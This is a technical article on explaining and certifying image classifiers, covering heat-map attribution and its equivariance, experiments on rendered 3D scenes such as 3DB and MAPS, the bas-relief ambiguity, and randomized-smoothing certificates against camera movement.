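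They then repeated the experiment with black coded as 1 and white as 0. The networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that uses random reference images, and one version of LRP now assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still assigned more importance to the watermarked area, probably because they respond to the watermark's edges.

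In the four-point example, reversing the scale has the same effect as subtracting 1. The pixels become 0.200, 0.307, 0.800 and 0.654, the weights change sign, and gradient × input gives −0.200, +0.307, −0.800 and +0.654, as in the table. The 2017 result is therefore not limited to networks with specially adjusted biases.

Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps mostly reflect striking features of the test picture. This may be slightly overstated for the watermark. The accuracy of networks trained without the watermark fell from 89.8% to 87.1% when half of the test pictures carried it, so it influenced some predictions, and some of the importance the maps gave it was justified. The lightness experiment changed only the brightness of the pictures, whereas a moving lamp would also have changed the shading.

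### Dividing the lamp's effect among the pixels

Even a map with a well-chosen reference image runs into a difficulty when the lamp turns. Suppose an engineer has a photograph from before the 10° turn and one from after it. With the earlier photograph as the reference image, integrated gradients divides the change in the score among the four pixels:

−0.012 − 0.059 + 0.057 + 0.040 ≈ 0.026

This is the most precise account a map of pixels can give, and every number in it is correct. But three of the four contributions are larger than the total effect. If point 2 had changed alone, the score would have fallen by 0.059, but adjusting the lamp never changes point 2 alone. The lamp, not any of the pixels, caused the rise in the score, and no pixel in the picture corresponds to the lamp.

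The map can't show that the change came from a lamp. Repainting the four points to albedos of about 0.79, 0.87, 0.51 and 0.35 under the original light would have produced the same second photograph, and therefore the same four contributions. An engineer should move the lamp back if the lighting changed, but find out who did the repainting if the paint changed.

A plain gradient map contains even less information about the turn, because it leaves out how much each pixel responds to the lamp. The network with weights −1, +1, +1 and −1 also gets values of equal size for all four pixels, although its score rises more than six times as much in the same turn. The signs distinguish the two networks, but many published maps show only sizes.

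A renderer can supply the missing responses, which is one reason to explain predictions by scene parameters.

### When the map should move

A change of viewpoint moves the evidence to different pixels. If somebody shifts a picture of a cat to the right and the network's answer stays the same, the bright area of the heat map should shift to the right with the cat. Mathematicians call this property equivariance. With A for the method that makes the map and t for the movement,

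A(t(image)) = t(A(image))

Crabbé and van der Schaar turned this equation into a score in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023). They make a map of the moved picture, move the map of the original picture in the same way, and compute the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 if the maps differ only by a positive overall factor. The score is the average similarity over a chosen set of movements. For explanations without positions, such as a list of the training examples that most influenced a prediction, they use a similar score for invariance, since a movement should leave the list unchanged.

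Gradient × input and integrated gradients provably score exactly 1 when three conditions all hold. The network's answer must not change at all, the movement must only rearrange pixels, and the reference image must look the same after the movement. A black reference image meets the last condition, but random ones generally don't.

Gradient SHAP uses random baselines. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested it on small pictures of clothes, using a network whose predictions don't change when the picture is shifted. In five examples they selected to show how the method can fail, the similarity between heat maps was only 0.06 to 0.21, although the predictions were the same.

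Ordinary networks rarely satisfy the first condition exactly. For networks designed to be almost unaffected by quarter turns and mirror images, the average scores under those changes on one set of photographs were 0.87 for integrated gradients, 0.85 for a related method called DeepLift and 0.81 for Gradient SHAP. These averages cover eight cases, including one in which the picture doesn't move. Without that case, the average for integrated gradients would be about 0.85.

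Crabbé and van der Schaar also followed one network through training. Its predictions stayed almost unaffected by the movements, while the agreement between its gradients broke down. Even a small ripple in the score can cause this. Adding 0.01 × sin(100 × brightness) to a score changes it by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 1, which is as large as any weight in the four-point network.

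Later work has tried to make maps move more reliably with the picture. *DAVE* (2026) averages over slightly transformed copies of a picture to remove the parts of its map that don't move with the picture. Nishankar and colleagues proved that the maps from their method move correctly if the network's internal features do. They then shifted pictures shown to Swin-T, a vision transformer that compares patches within small windows. Its features didn't follow the shift exactly, but the rank correlation between maps was about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. The agreement fell as the features departed further from the shift, which they take as a sign that the map follows the network.

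A map that doesn't move may therefore be accurate. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a network can give a picture and its mirror image the same label while relying on different parts of the object, and a faithful map should show this. They trained networks to use matching regions in both versions. The overlap between the regions highlighted before and after a flip rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for one vision transformer and from 0.15 to 0.23 for a larger one.

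Some of that rise may come from the measure, which penalises large regions. In a related test, the training shrank the highlighted area from 55% to 31% of the picture. The training raised average accuracy on cropped, rotated, stretched and rescaled photographs by only 0.55 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for another network, and slightly lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs.

### Surfaces that appear and vanish

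All these tests used flat pictures, where every part of the heat map has a matching place after the picture moves. Even for flat pictures, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proves equivariance only for movements that send each pixel to exactly one other pixel, such as quarter turns and reflections. The proof doesn't cover turning a real camera, which stretches parts of the image and blends neighbouring pixels.

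Moving the camera sideways causes a more basic problem. In the earlier example of a cup in front of a wall, a heat map that moved with the objects would have to shift farther at the cup than at the wall, and the old map has no values for the strip of wall that comes into view. Crabbé and van der Schaar's definition excludes such cases because it requires every movement to be reversible, and shifting pixels back cannot recover a surface that has become hidden.

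Completeness, the requirement that a heat map's values add up to the network's score minus its score for a reference image, can conflict with keeping each part's value the same when the viewpoint changes. Suppose a network gives a mug a score of 0.9, with 0.6 coming from the handle and 0.3 from the body, and gives the black reference image a score of 0. The mug then turns until the handle disappears, and the score is still 0.9. If the body keeps its value of 0.3, the map no longer adds up to the score. For the map to add up, values elsewhere have to rise by 0.6, most likely on the body. In this case the map should change, because the network now recognises the mug without its handle.

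Distance causes a similar conflict. At half the distance, the mug covers four times as many pixels. If each visible point on the mug keeps the same heat-map value per pixel, the mug's total quadruples.

A fairer test would compare only surface points visible in both views, and would add up the heat map's values over patches of surface instead of counting pixels. This requires knowing which pixels in the two views show the same point. A renderer can supply that information, but it is hard to get from photographs. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) tested whether networks' features can be used to match such points. Matching parts of objects with features from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was accurate between similar viewpoints but produced systematic errors between very different ones.

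### What heat maps claim to show

Defenders of heat maps can reply to much of this criticism that a heat map is supposed to show where in a picture the evidence for a prediction lies, not which physical change would alter the prediction. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as highlighting the most important pixels for a given prediction of a given network. It distinguishes this from measuring how informative a pixel is in the data, which doesn't depend on any one network. A doctor who wants to know whether a network relied on a tumour or on a label in the corner of a scan needs a location, and doesn't need to know how the room's lighting would affect the prediction.

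This is a good answer to the complaint that a map can't identify the lamp. It also answers part of the lightness experiment, since Clark and colleagues tested whether maps reveal what is informative, which is a stronger claim than that they show where a network's evidence lies. It works less well against the two networks that always agree, because the evidence in a picture of a digit can't depend on whether a programmer stores black as 0 or as −1. A defender could correctly reply that each map is right relative to its own reference image, but then anyone who publishes a map also has to publish the reference.

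The claim about evidence is also hard to check, because nobody has a perfect map to compare with. A common test blacks out the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how fast the network's score falls. Gevaert and colleagues found that different tests of this kind seem to measure different things, and that results on one set of images may not carry over to another. Blacking out scattered pixels also produces images unlike any in the network's training set.

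Nishankar and colleagues found that covering important regions often barely changes the predictions of modern vision transformers, so one popular version of the test is no better than noise. Another test checks whether the map's highest point lies on the object. A fixed blob at the centre passes this test almost every time on photographs with large objects in the middle, even though it doesn't use the image.

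Engineers now also use heat maps to change how models behave. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lists work that uses them to correct a vision model's reliance on misleading clues and to steer what language models write, and warns that the maps' known flaws can carry over into these procedures. An engineer who changes a network because its map lit up in a bright photograph assumes the map shows what the network learned. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, that assumption could have led an engineer to correct a network for using brightness when it had not learned to use it.

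## Explaining predictions by experiments on a rendered scene

With a three-dimensional model of a scene, an engineer can change one physical property, render the scene again and see whether the network's prediction changes. Everything else stays the same, so any change in the prediction comes from that property. The engineer can therefore identify a lamp or a camera angle as the cause, which a heat map cannot show.

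Zeng and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on scene attacks that had fooled a classifier. Each attack had changed 14 numbers, so it was unclear which changes had caused the error. They sorted the numbers into four groups (lighting, rotation, position and colour), then applied the attack's changes to some groups and left the others at their original values. This gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, including the original scene and the full attack.

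In one image, the combined harm from changing the colour and the rotation was close to the sum of their separate effects. In another, rotation alone had little effect, but adding it to the change of colour caused a 26% drop in what the paper calls accuracy, which for a single image must mean the network's confidence in the correct label. A third image was especially sensitive to rotation. These are selected examples of successful attacks, so we can't tell from them how common these patterns are.

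### Sharing out a joint effect

An invented example shows the difficulty of dividing such a drop between two causes. A network chooses between two labels, and its margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of the other. The usual formula turns the margin into a confidence:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−margin))

| Scene | Margin | Confidence in the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 0.98 |
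| Rotated | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| Recoloured | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Rotated and recoloured | −0.6 | 0.35 |

Rotation alone lowers the confidence by 0.03 and recolouring alone by 0.36, but together they lower it by 0.63. The extra 0.24 is an interaction effect that can't be attributed to either change alone.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, split the interaction equally. They average each change's effect over every order in which somebody could make the changes. Rotating the object first costs 0.03, and rotating it after recolouring costs 0.27, so

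rotation's share = (0.03 + 0.27) ÷ 2 = 0.15

colour's share = (0.36 + 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.48

The shares add up to 0.63, the whole drop. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) lists Shapley values, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation as methods whose shares add up to the whole, at least approximately.

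However, no single experiment on this object gives rotation an effect of 0.15. Rotating the object lowers the network's confidence by 0.03 when the colour is normal, and turning it back raises the confidence by 0.27 when the colour has changed. A second object, for which rotation always lowers the confidence by 0.15 and recolouring always lowers it by 0.48, would have the same Shapley values. When both have been changed, correcting only the rotation would raise the confidence almost twice as much for the first object as for the second.

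The shares also depend on how the engineer groups the parameters. If colour, rotation and position cause a drop of 0.24 only when all three change, each gets a share of 0.08. If the engineer treats rotation and position as one factor, "pose", colour's share rises to 0.12, although the scene and the network are the same.

Whether two changes interact can depend on which output is measured. In the table, rotation always lowers the margin by 1.1 and recolouring always lowers it by 3.5, so their effects on the margin add exactly. They interact only in their effect on the confidence, because the formula compresses differences near 0 and 1. The 26% drop that Zeng and colleagues found could partly have the same cause, and measuring the margins for the same 16 combinations would show how much.

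With only 16 combinations, an engineer can publish all the results and leave out the Shapley values, but treating all 14 numbers separately would require 16,384 renderings.

### Searching a larger set of scenes

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a general tool for such experiments. The user supplies three-dimensional models of objects and surroundings, then chooses what may vary, such as the object's pose, the zoom or the background. A search rule picks the combinations, Blender renders them, and the program records the network's prediction for each picture. A dashboard shows how accuracy depends on any one or two of the chosen properties.

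Leclerc and colleagues tested ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, on 3D models of 16 kinds of objects. Its average accuracy in front of a grey pier was a fifth of its accuracy in a factory yard. They also rendered a coffee mug in 408 surroundings. The network did best with skies, fields and mountains, and worst with indoor and city scenes. This is surprising if the network uses the background as a clue, since mugs are usually indoors. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of edges in the background rose, so clutter may matter more here than familiarity.

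Varying two properties together revealed an error that averages for each property alone would have hidden. The network generally recognised an orange well at double zoom, but failed at that zoom in one brightly lit mountain scene.

*3DB* can also change an object's surface without altering its shape. When Leclerc and colleagues covered objects in animal skins such as zebra or crocodile, accuracy on views the network had classified correctly fell by 90–95%. The network's answers usually matched the skin better than the shape. But for a pitcher, the most common answer was "vase", perhaps because vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the network had to learn their shape.

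A table of two properties is easy to read, but nine properties have 36 pairs. *MAPS* describes an experiment that summarises them with a regression. For each object in 100 classes, the researchers rendered 5,000 scenes in which nine properties of the camera, light and background varied together. They then fitted a formula to the margins of each of 20 networks:

margin ≈ constant + Σ aⱼθⱼ + Σ bⱼθⱼ² + Σ cⱼₖθⱼθₖ

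Here θⱼ is the value of property j, and the last sum has a term for each pair of properties. The coefficient cⱼₖ measures how much the effect of property j changes with property k. In a simpler version with only the a terms, camera distance had the largest average effect. Camera elevation had a strong squared effect, so views from far above or below were especially harmful. The three lighting properties mattered less.

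This ranking depends on how far each property could vary. Camera distance ranged from 1 to 8, and moving the camera across that range shrinks a small object's image to about a sixty-fourth of its largest area, so the effect of distance is unsurprising. Comparing networks over the same ranges is more informative. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet matched each other in accuracy on both ordinary photographs and the rendered scenes, but they responded very differently to the lamp's power and the background's saturation.

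### Accuracy on the surface of an object

Leclerc and colleagues also mapped the network's accuracy onto the surface of an object instead of onto a picture. For each rendering, *3DB* can record which point on the object's surface each pixel shows. The program then calculates the network's accuracy on all the renderings in which a given point is visible, and colours the point accordingly. The map covers the whole object, including parts that any single photograph would hide, and stays fixed to the object when the camera moves.

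A surface point's colour doesn't prove that the network uses that point. Neighbouring points are visible in nearly the same renderings, so they get nearly the same accuracy even if only one of them matters. For example, the network's accuracy was high when the bottom rim of the mug was visible, but the cause could be anything else visible in those renderings. Leclerc and colleagues therefore treat the maps as a source of hypotheses to test.

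One map showed that accuracy fell when the inside of the mug was visible. The researchers looked through the training photographs and noticed that the mugs usually contained coffee, whereas the rendered mug was empty. They therefore added a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered the mixtures from viewpoints that showed the inside.

The network gave the same answer for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. Adding water shifted the answers toward "bucket", and adding milk shifted them toward "cup" or "pill bottle". One researcher went from the hypothesis to this result in less than a day.

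The experiment shows that the liquid affects the network's answer, and the direction of the effect fits the hypothesis. The 20.7% is harder to interpret because a viewpoint counts as unstable if even one mixture changes the answer, so testing more mixtures can only lower the figure. The network also recognised this mug in only 13.4% of the renderings that showed it in an easy pose on a white background. A useful comparison would change a similar number of pixels in an irrelevant way, such as by changing the colour of the table. To confirm that the training photographs were responsible, somebody would have to train a network on photographs of empty mugs and repeat the test.

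### Rebuilding the scenes in a real room

An experiment on rendered images might find a cause that only reflects a flaw in the renderer. To check, Leclerc and colleagues built a detailed model of a real studio and used it to choose, for each of several objects, five scenes that the network classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They then recreated the scenes in the studio. A phone app overlaid a translucent copy of each rendering on the camera's view so they could line up the real object with it before taking the photograph.

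In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Since half of the renderings were errors by design, unrelated results would have agreed 50% of the time. The higher agreement is therefore good evidence that many of the errors also occur in real photographs, though two errors counted as agreement even if the wrong labels differed.

Agreement was lower for metal objects, such as a hammer and a drill, than for a bowl, a mug and a sandal. The usual way of building a three-dimensional model from photographs cannot measure how metallic or reflective a surface is, and it often stores reflections as part of the object's colour. When the model hammer turns, a reflection stored this way stays fixed to the surface instead of sliding along it as a real reflection would. Leclerc and colleagues adjusted the materials by hand and suggested that more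 precise adjustments might improve the agreement, but did not test this.

### Using gradients to find a cause

*3DB* tries many scenes without using gradients. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the chain rule to find a small change to the scene that makes the network fail. The changed scene, called a semantic counterexample, provides an explanation of the form "the network would have been wrong if the bus had been turned slightly."

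They adapted three pixel attacks to adjust scene parameters and tested them on VGG-16 with rendered objects in 12 classes. Rotation had the most influence of these parameters. The table compares the strongest of the three attacks with methods that sample rotations without using gradients.

| How the scene changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change | 98.6% |
| Random rotations up to 17° | 83.0% |
| Random rotations up to 43° | 58.2% |
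| Strongest gradient attack | 48.5% |
| Evenly spread rotations up to 43° | 27.4% |

Evenly spread sampling did the most damage, but needed five times as many trials to find an effective counterexample. Some classes were much more fragile than others. All three gradient attacks reduced accuracy to zero on buses but left it above 83% on aeroplanes.

In a survey, 30 people named the objects in the counterexamples correctly 98% of the time, so unrecognisable pictures don't explain the network's errors. Retraining the network on counterexamples from the strongest attack raised its accuracy on counterexamples made for the original network from 48.5% to 95.0%. When Jain and colleagues attacked the retrained network again, its accuracy was 87.9%.

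Jain and colleagues, like Zeng and colleagues, had no obvious way to compare the sizes of different scene changes. Their counterexamples also changed several parameters at once, so finding out which changes were necessary would require a subset test like the one by Zeng and colleagues.

The gradient can also serve as an explanation without any search. *Scene Parameter Saliency via Differentiable Light Transport* (Beresna and Fiume, 2026) rendered a dining room with light that bounced up to six times and computed how ResNet-50's score for "folding chair" would respond to a small change in each material. It then coloured every object by the size of its material's gradient. The result looks like a heat map, but every pixel of a uniformly painted wall has the same colour because the gradient is computed for the wall's material as a whole.

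The room's left wall was chrome, and the map showed that the wall's material influenced the score through reflections. A pixel gradient can mark the reflected image but can't attribute it to the wall's shininess.

In the earlier four-point example, this method would give the lamp's angle a value of +0.146 per radian, and the albedos of the four points values of +1.00, −0.87, +0.50 and −0.87 per unit of albedo. This separates the effect of the lamp from that of the paint, but their different units make them hard to rank. Beresna and Fiume face the same difficulty when they compare a surface's reflectance with its index of refraction, which describes how strongly a material bends light.

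They checked their method by slightly changing the highest-ranked materials, one at a time, and measuring the effect. For a measure of glare in a kitchen, the effects followed the predicted order exactly. For average brightness in a living room, the method ranked the top material correctly, but its order for the smaller effects was less reliable because of random noise in the renderer. These checks didn't cover the classifier's score, which is probably less smooth than either measure.

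Beresna and Fiume also point out that gradients describe only small changes and miss interactions. In the invented table, the slope of the confidence at the original scene predicts that rotating and recolouring the object will lower the confidence by 0.08, but it actually falls by 0.63. They used the score before the network converts it to a confidence, which avoids this problem but still misses interactions in the score itself.

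Other recent methods use scenes to study what happens inside a network. *Beyond Pixels* (2025) describes a method that adjusts a three-dimensional shape until it strongly activates a chosen neuron in a model of a monkey's visual cortex. The researchers then turned the shape under fixed light, and separately moved the light around the fixed shape. Their example neuron still responded strongly when the shape was rotated moderately.

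In *MRD*, Beilharz and Wallis (2025) look for physically different scenes that produce the same activation in a vision model. If two scenes with different lamps produce identical activations at some layer, no later layer can distinguish the lamps unless it receives information from elsewhere.

*NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2025) examines a network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a picture. A program builds a three-dimensional scene so that the network estimates the correct viewpoints from renderings of it. The network probably relies on the details that appear in this scene.

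### Choosing what to vary

An experiment can identify only the causes that somebody thought to include. Leclerc and colleagues made the liquid in the mug a parameter because they had looked at the training photographs and suspected that it affected the prediction. The nine properties in *MAPS* don't include other objects in the scene, texture or anything that blocks the view, so its regression can't detect their effects.

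These experiments also require a good 3D model of the object. *MAPS* searched by hand for realistic models of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found suitable ones for 560. These models cover more than 80% of the classes of musical instruments, furniture and vehicles, but only about 13% of the mammals, including 5 of 118 dog breeds. An engineer whose network confuses dog breeds would first have to obtain new models.

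Changing one parameter of a scene can also change which objects are visible, or it can leave the picture unchanged. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026) tested programs that score how well a three-dimensional scene matches a written description. Moving the camera from overhead to eye level changed the scores of several CLIP models by 21% to 39%, and those of another model, BLIP-2, by 168%. Part of the change in scores is legitimate, because an overhead camera may hide things that the description mentions. In 13% of the overhead scenes, changing the background didn't alter the picture because the scene covered the background completely. Including those pictures in an average makes the background seem less important than it is when visible.

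Pairing images carefully removes some other side effects. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) tests whether a vision model's features contain the viewing direction. The researchers re-rendered the same views with different shapes, colours, floors or lights, but kept the cameras and object positions fixed. They also used the same split between training and test images, so a difference between two results couldn't come from an easier set of views.

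### Two scenes behind one photograph

The experiments above start from a scene that somebody built. To explain a network's answer to an existing photograph, an engineer must first recover the scene, and more than one scene can fit the same photograph.

Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999), in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, proved this for matte objects under distant lamps, seen by a camera so far away that its lines of sight are parallel. Their name for the problem comes from bas-reliefs, shallow carvings that look fully three-dimensional from the front. If the depth of a surface changes to

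new depth = λ × depth + μx + νy

where x and y are positions in the image and λ is positive, then suitable changes of albedo and lighting produce exactly the same picture. A λ below 1 flattens the object, and μ and ν add a slope.

The reason lies in the formula for a matte pixel. With b for the surface normal multiplied by the albedo, and s for the direction of the light multiplied by its strength, a lit pixel equals b · s. The new depth multiplies b by a matrix G⁻ᵀ, once the albedo has been adjusted. Multiplying s by the matching matrix G cancels the change:

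(G⁻ᵀb) · (Gs) = b · s

The shadows also fall on the same pixels. Adding more distant lamps doesn't help, because each lamp has a counterpart in the altered scene.

For example, a lamp 20° to the right of the camera's line of sight shines on a ridge with two 45° slopes and a flat top. A second ridge is half as deep and has darker slopes, and its lamp is at 36° and 16% stronger.

| Part of the ridge | Full depth: angle, albedo | Half depth: angle, albedo | Pixel in both pictures |
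|---|---|---|---|
| Slope facing the lamp | 45°, 0.80 | 26.6°, 0.63 | 0.725 |
| Flat top | 0°, 0.80 | 0°, 0.80 | 0.752 |
| Slope facing away | −45°, 0.80 | −26.6°, 0.63 | 0.338 |

The two pictures are identical, so any network makes the same prediction for both, but explanations of that prediction in terms of the lamp can differ. Turning the lamp farther to the right brightens the near slope of the deep ridge by 0.34 per radian, because the light moves toward that slope's normal. On the shallow ridge, the lamp has already passed the normal, so the same turn darkens the near slope by 0.12 per radian. If the network's score depends on that slope's brightness, turning the lamp changes the score in opposite directions in the two scenes.

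According to Belhumeur and colleagues, knowing the albedo and the strength of the lamps leaves only one alternative to the object's true shape, in which near and far are reversed, and cast shadows can rule that out. Moving the camera far enough also helps, but under their assumptions a small unknown movement still doesn't reveal how flat the object is. With an ordinary camera nearby, two views are enough in principle, though a small movement between them makes the depth estimate very sensitive to noise.

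## Guarantees against camera movement

Testing a network at a few hundred camera angles doesn't show what it does at the angles in between. A certificate is a proof that the network's answer stays the same for every change up to a stated limit, including changes nobody tested. Most certificates limit how much the pixels change, so each one covers a norm ball around a photograph.

A norm ball must be very large to cover even a small turn of the camera. Suppose a photograph shows a post 17 pixels wide and 300 tall, with a brightness of 0.2, in front of a wall with a brightness of 0.8. With the focal length of 500 pixel widths used earlier, a 2° turn shifts the post by about its own width. The 5,100 pixels the post leaves and the 5,100 it moves onto each change by 0.6, so the total change has a Euclidean norm of about 61. Painting over the post to match the wall would change only 5,100 pixels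 and have a norm of about 43. Any ball centered on the original photograph that contains the turned one therefore also contains one without a post, and a network that detects posts should not give both the same answer.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in general terms in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. A large enough ball may contain every picture a moving camera could take, but it also contains so many other pictures that a proof about all of them fails.

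### Training against pixel noise

Pixel certificates might still help indirectly, because training a network to resist pixel changes can also make it steadier under some other changes. Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that training on noisy pictures or on pixel attacks helped networks handle all types of noise and many types of blur, but made them worse at handling fog and altered contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, training on pixel attacks lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

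Noise varies from one pixel to the next, while fog and changes in contrast mostly affect broad areas. The training made networks less sensitive to fine patterns but more sensitive to the coarsest ones. Shading from a lamp is also coarse, so the same training could make a network less robust to new lighting, although these tests didn't include a moving lamp.

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes networks trained to rely on patterns of a chosen size. Networks that relied on coarse patterns did best on blurred pictures, while responding to patterns of all sizes helped with weather and digital corruptions. The study didn't repeat the test of training on pixel attacks, but Durand and colleagues examined networks trained that way and found them less robust to most camera movements than to pixel changes. This agrees with the earlier results on shifted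 digits and unfamiliar viewpoints.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one that comes with a certificate. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits the method to two papers from 2019. In its original form, it works on pixels:

1. A program adds random noise to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
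2. The network classifies the noisy picture.
3. The program repeats this many times and returns the most common label.
4. From the counts, it computes a cautious low estimate of the winning label's probability, pA, and a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's, pB.

The winning label then stays the same for every pixel change with a Euclidean norm below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. It is 2.33 for p = 0.99 and −2.33 for p = 0.01.

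The formula works because changing the photograph moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The new cloud overlaps the old one, which limits how much the vote can change. In the worst case, all the copies with the wrong label lie beyond a flat boundary, and the photograph moves straight toward it. R is the distance at which the vote could tie.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 1.16. The photograph with the shifted post is 52 times as far away. For R to reach it, σ would have to be about 26, and noise 26 times as large as the range from black to white would make any picture unrecognizable.

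### Voting over camera angles

The same vote can use random camera angles instead of random pixel noise. The program turns the camera by an angle drawn from a bell curve, obtains the picture from there, and lets the network classify it. For σ = 2°, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

R = (2° ÷ 2) × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 4.7°

The vote therefore gives the same answer for any turn of less than 4.7° in either direction. In the worst case, the network is correct at every angle up to 4.7° to the right and wrong beyond it, so 1% of the random angles produce an error. Turning the camera 4.7° to the right raises that share to half, and the vote ties. After a turn of 2°, at least 91% of the votes would still be correct on average. If the vote is less decisive, with pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.2, the radius R is only 1.7°.

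The formula holds under four conditions:

- The random angles follow a bell curve with a known σ, centred on the camera's current direction.
- Turning the camera by one angle and then another gives the same picture as turning it once by their sum.
- pA and pB really do bound the probabilities. Since they come from a sample, this holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99%.
- The pictures used for the vote match what the real camera would record.

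The certificate applies to the vote, not to the network's answer for a single photograph. Before each decision, a robot that relies on the certificate has to either shake its camera to capture the other views or render them.

### When two turns don't add up

Rotating a flat photograph in software breaks the second condition, because the new pixel positions fall between the old ones and the program has to interpolate. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) identifies this interpolation as the main obstacle to certifying rotations and shifts.

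Two half-pixel shifts blur an edge that a single whole-pixel shift keeps sharp. For example, the values 0, 0, 1, 1 in a row of four pixels form a sharp edge. A half-pixel shift averages each neighbouring pair, which gives 0, 0.5, 1. A second half-pixel shift gives 0.25, 0.75, but a single whole-pixel shift gives 0, 1. Fischer and colleagues add a bound on this error to the certificate.

Shifting a photograph also loses part of the picture at its borders. If a program fills empty space with black, shifting the photograph five pixels right and then five pixels left replaces a strip of the picture with black. Hidden surfaces are a worse problem, because no calculation on the first photograph can reveal the wall behind a cup.

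*TSS* (2020) presents transformation-specific smoothing, a general method that accounts for these differences. If two changes of the same kind always combine into another change of that kind, the program estimates pA and pB and applies a formula for that kind of change. For changes that don't combine exactly, such as rotating a flat photograph, it checks many closely spaced settings and bounds the error between them. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complicated changes and gets similar results to *TSS* on simple ones such as blurring and shifting.

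### A camera in a simulated room

Computing each view from a three-dimensional model of the scene, instead of from an earlier picture, avoids both interpolation and missing surfaces. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* to certify classifiers against camera movement. They simulated a room with one of 20 objects on a table and stored it as a dense cloud of coloured points, 2.5 mm apart. For each pixel, their renderer selects the nearest point that projects onto it.

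The table shows results in percent for ResNet-50 on 120 test pictures, with 1,000 random camera positions per vote. The last column gives certified accuracy, which is the share of pictures that the vote labels correctly and for which R covers the whole range.

| Camera movement | Range | Not moved | Worst of 100 positions | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward or away from the object | ±10 cm | 86.7 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
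| Sideways | ±5 cm | 86.7 | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| Up or down | ±5 cm | 94.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 |
| Turn about the line of sight | ±7° | 95.0 | 91.7 | 88.3 |
| Tilt up or down | ±2.5° | 94.2 | 91.7 | 86.7 |
| Turn left or right | ±2.5° | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.7 |

Apart from sampling error, the vote's true worst-case accuracy lies between the last two columns. These are mostly close together, so the certified accuracy is usually close to the true one. Each row comes from a network trained on pictures with the same kind of random movement. Without that training, the certified accuracies were only 51% to 72%.

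The ranges differ in how much they change the picture. The test cameras stood 2.8 m from the object, so moving one by 10 cm changes the object's apparent size by less than 4%, but a turn of 2.5° shifts the picture by 17 of its 160 pixels. The robot tests in LIBERO-Plus turned the camera by up to 10° and moved it to as much as twice its original distance, far beyond the ranges that most of these certificates cover.

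Hu and colleagues also put a camera on a real robot arm and used ten views per vote. Across the six kinds of movement, voting raised the worst-of-ten accuracy by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points. They didn't compute certificates for the real camera, whose pictures may not match the point cloud's.

### A chain of small balls

*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to shake the camera before every decision. Its method covers a camera movement with thousands of small pixel balls, since a single ball is too small to cover it all. The program renders images at closely spaced camera positions and runs a vote with pixel noise on each. It then checks that all the votes agree and that the balls leave no gaps.

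If the steps are small enough, each pixel at an in-between position has the value it has at one end of the step or the other. The in-between picture's squared distances to the two end pictures then add up to the squared distance between them. So the nearer end is at most that distance divided by √2 away, and the certificate holds if

largest distance between neighbouring pictures ÷ √2 < smallest R along the chain

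The table compares the methods when the camera moves up to 10 mm toward or away from the object. The denoiser is a diffusion model that removes the noise before the network classifies the picture.

| Method | Pictures rendered | Seconds per image | Certified accuracy | With denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over camera positions | 10,000 | 2,086 | 49.1% | not applicable |
| Chain of balls, whole room known | 3,500 | 173 | 22.3% | 39.2% |
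| Chain of balls, one view with depth | 5,900 | 480 | 23.1% | 40.0% |

The abstract's "approximately 80% certified accuracy" means 80% of the older method's 49.1%. That 49.1% is far below the 81.7% from 2022, even though it covers a range ten times smaller. It is probably lower because the comparison used networks trained for pixel noise.

Pixel noise lowers accuracy even when the camera stays still. In the test of left-right turns with σ = 0.75, the vote was correct on only 31.6% of unmoved pictures. For turns of up to 2.5°, it was correct on 11.7% at the worst of 100 angles, and the certified accuracy was 5.8%.

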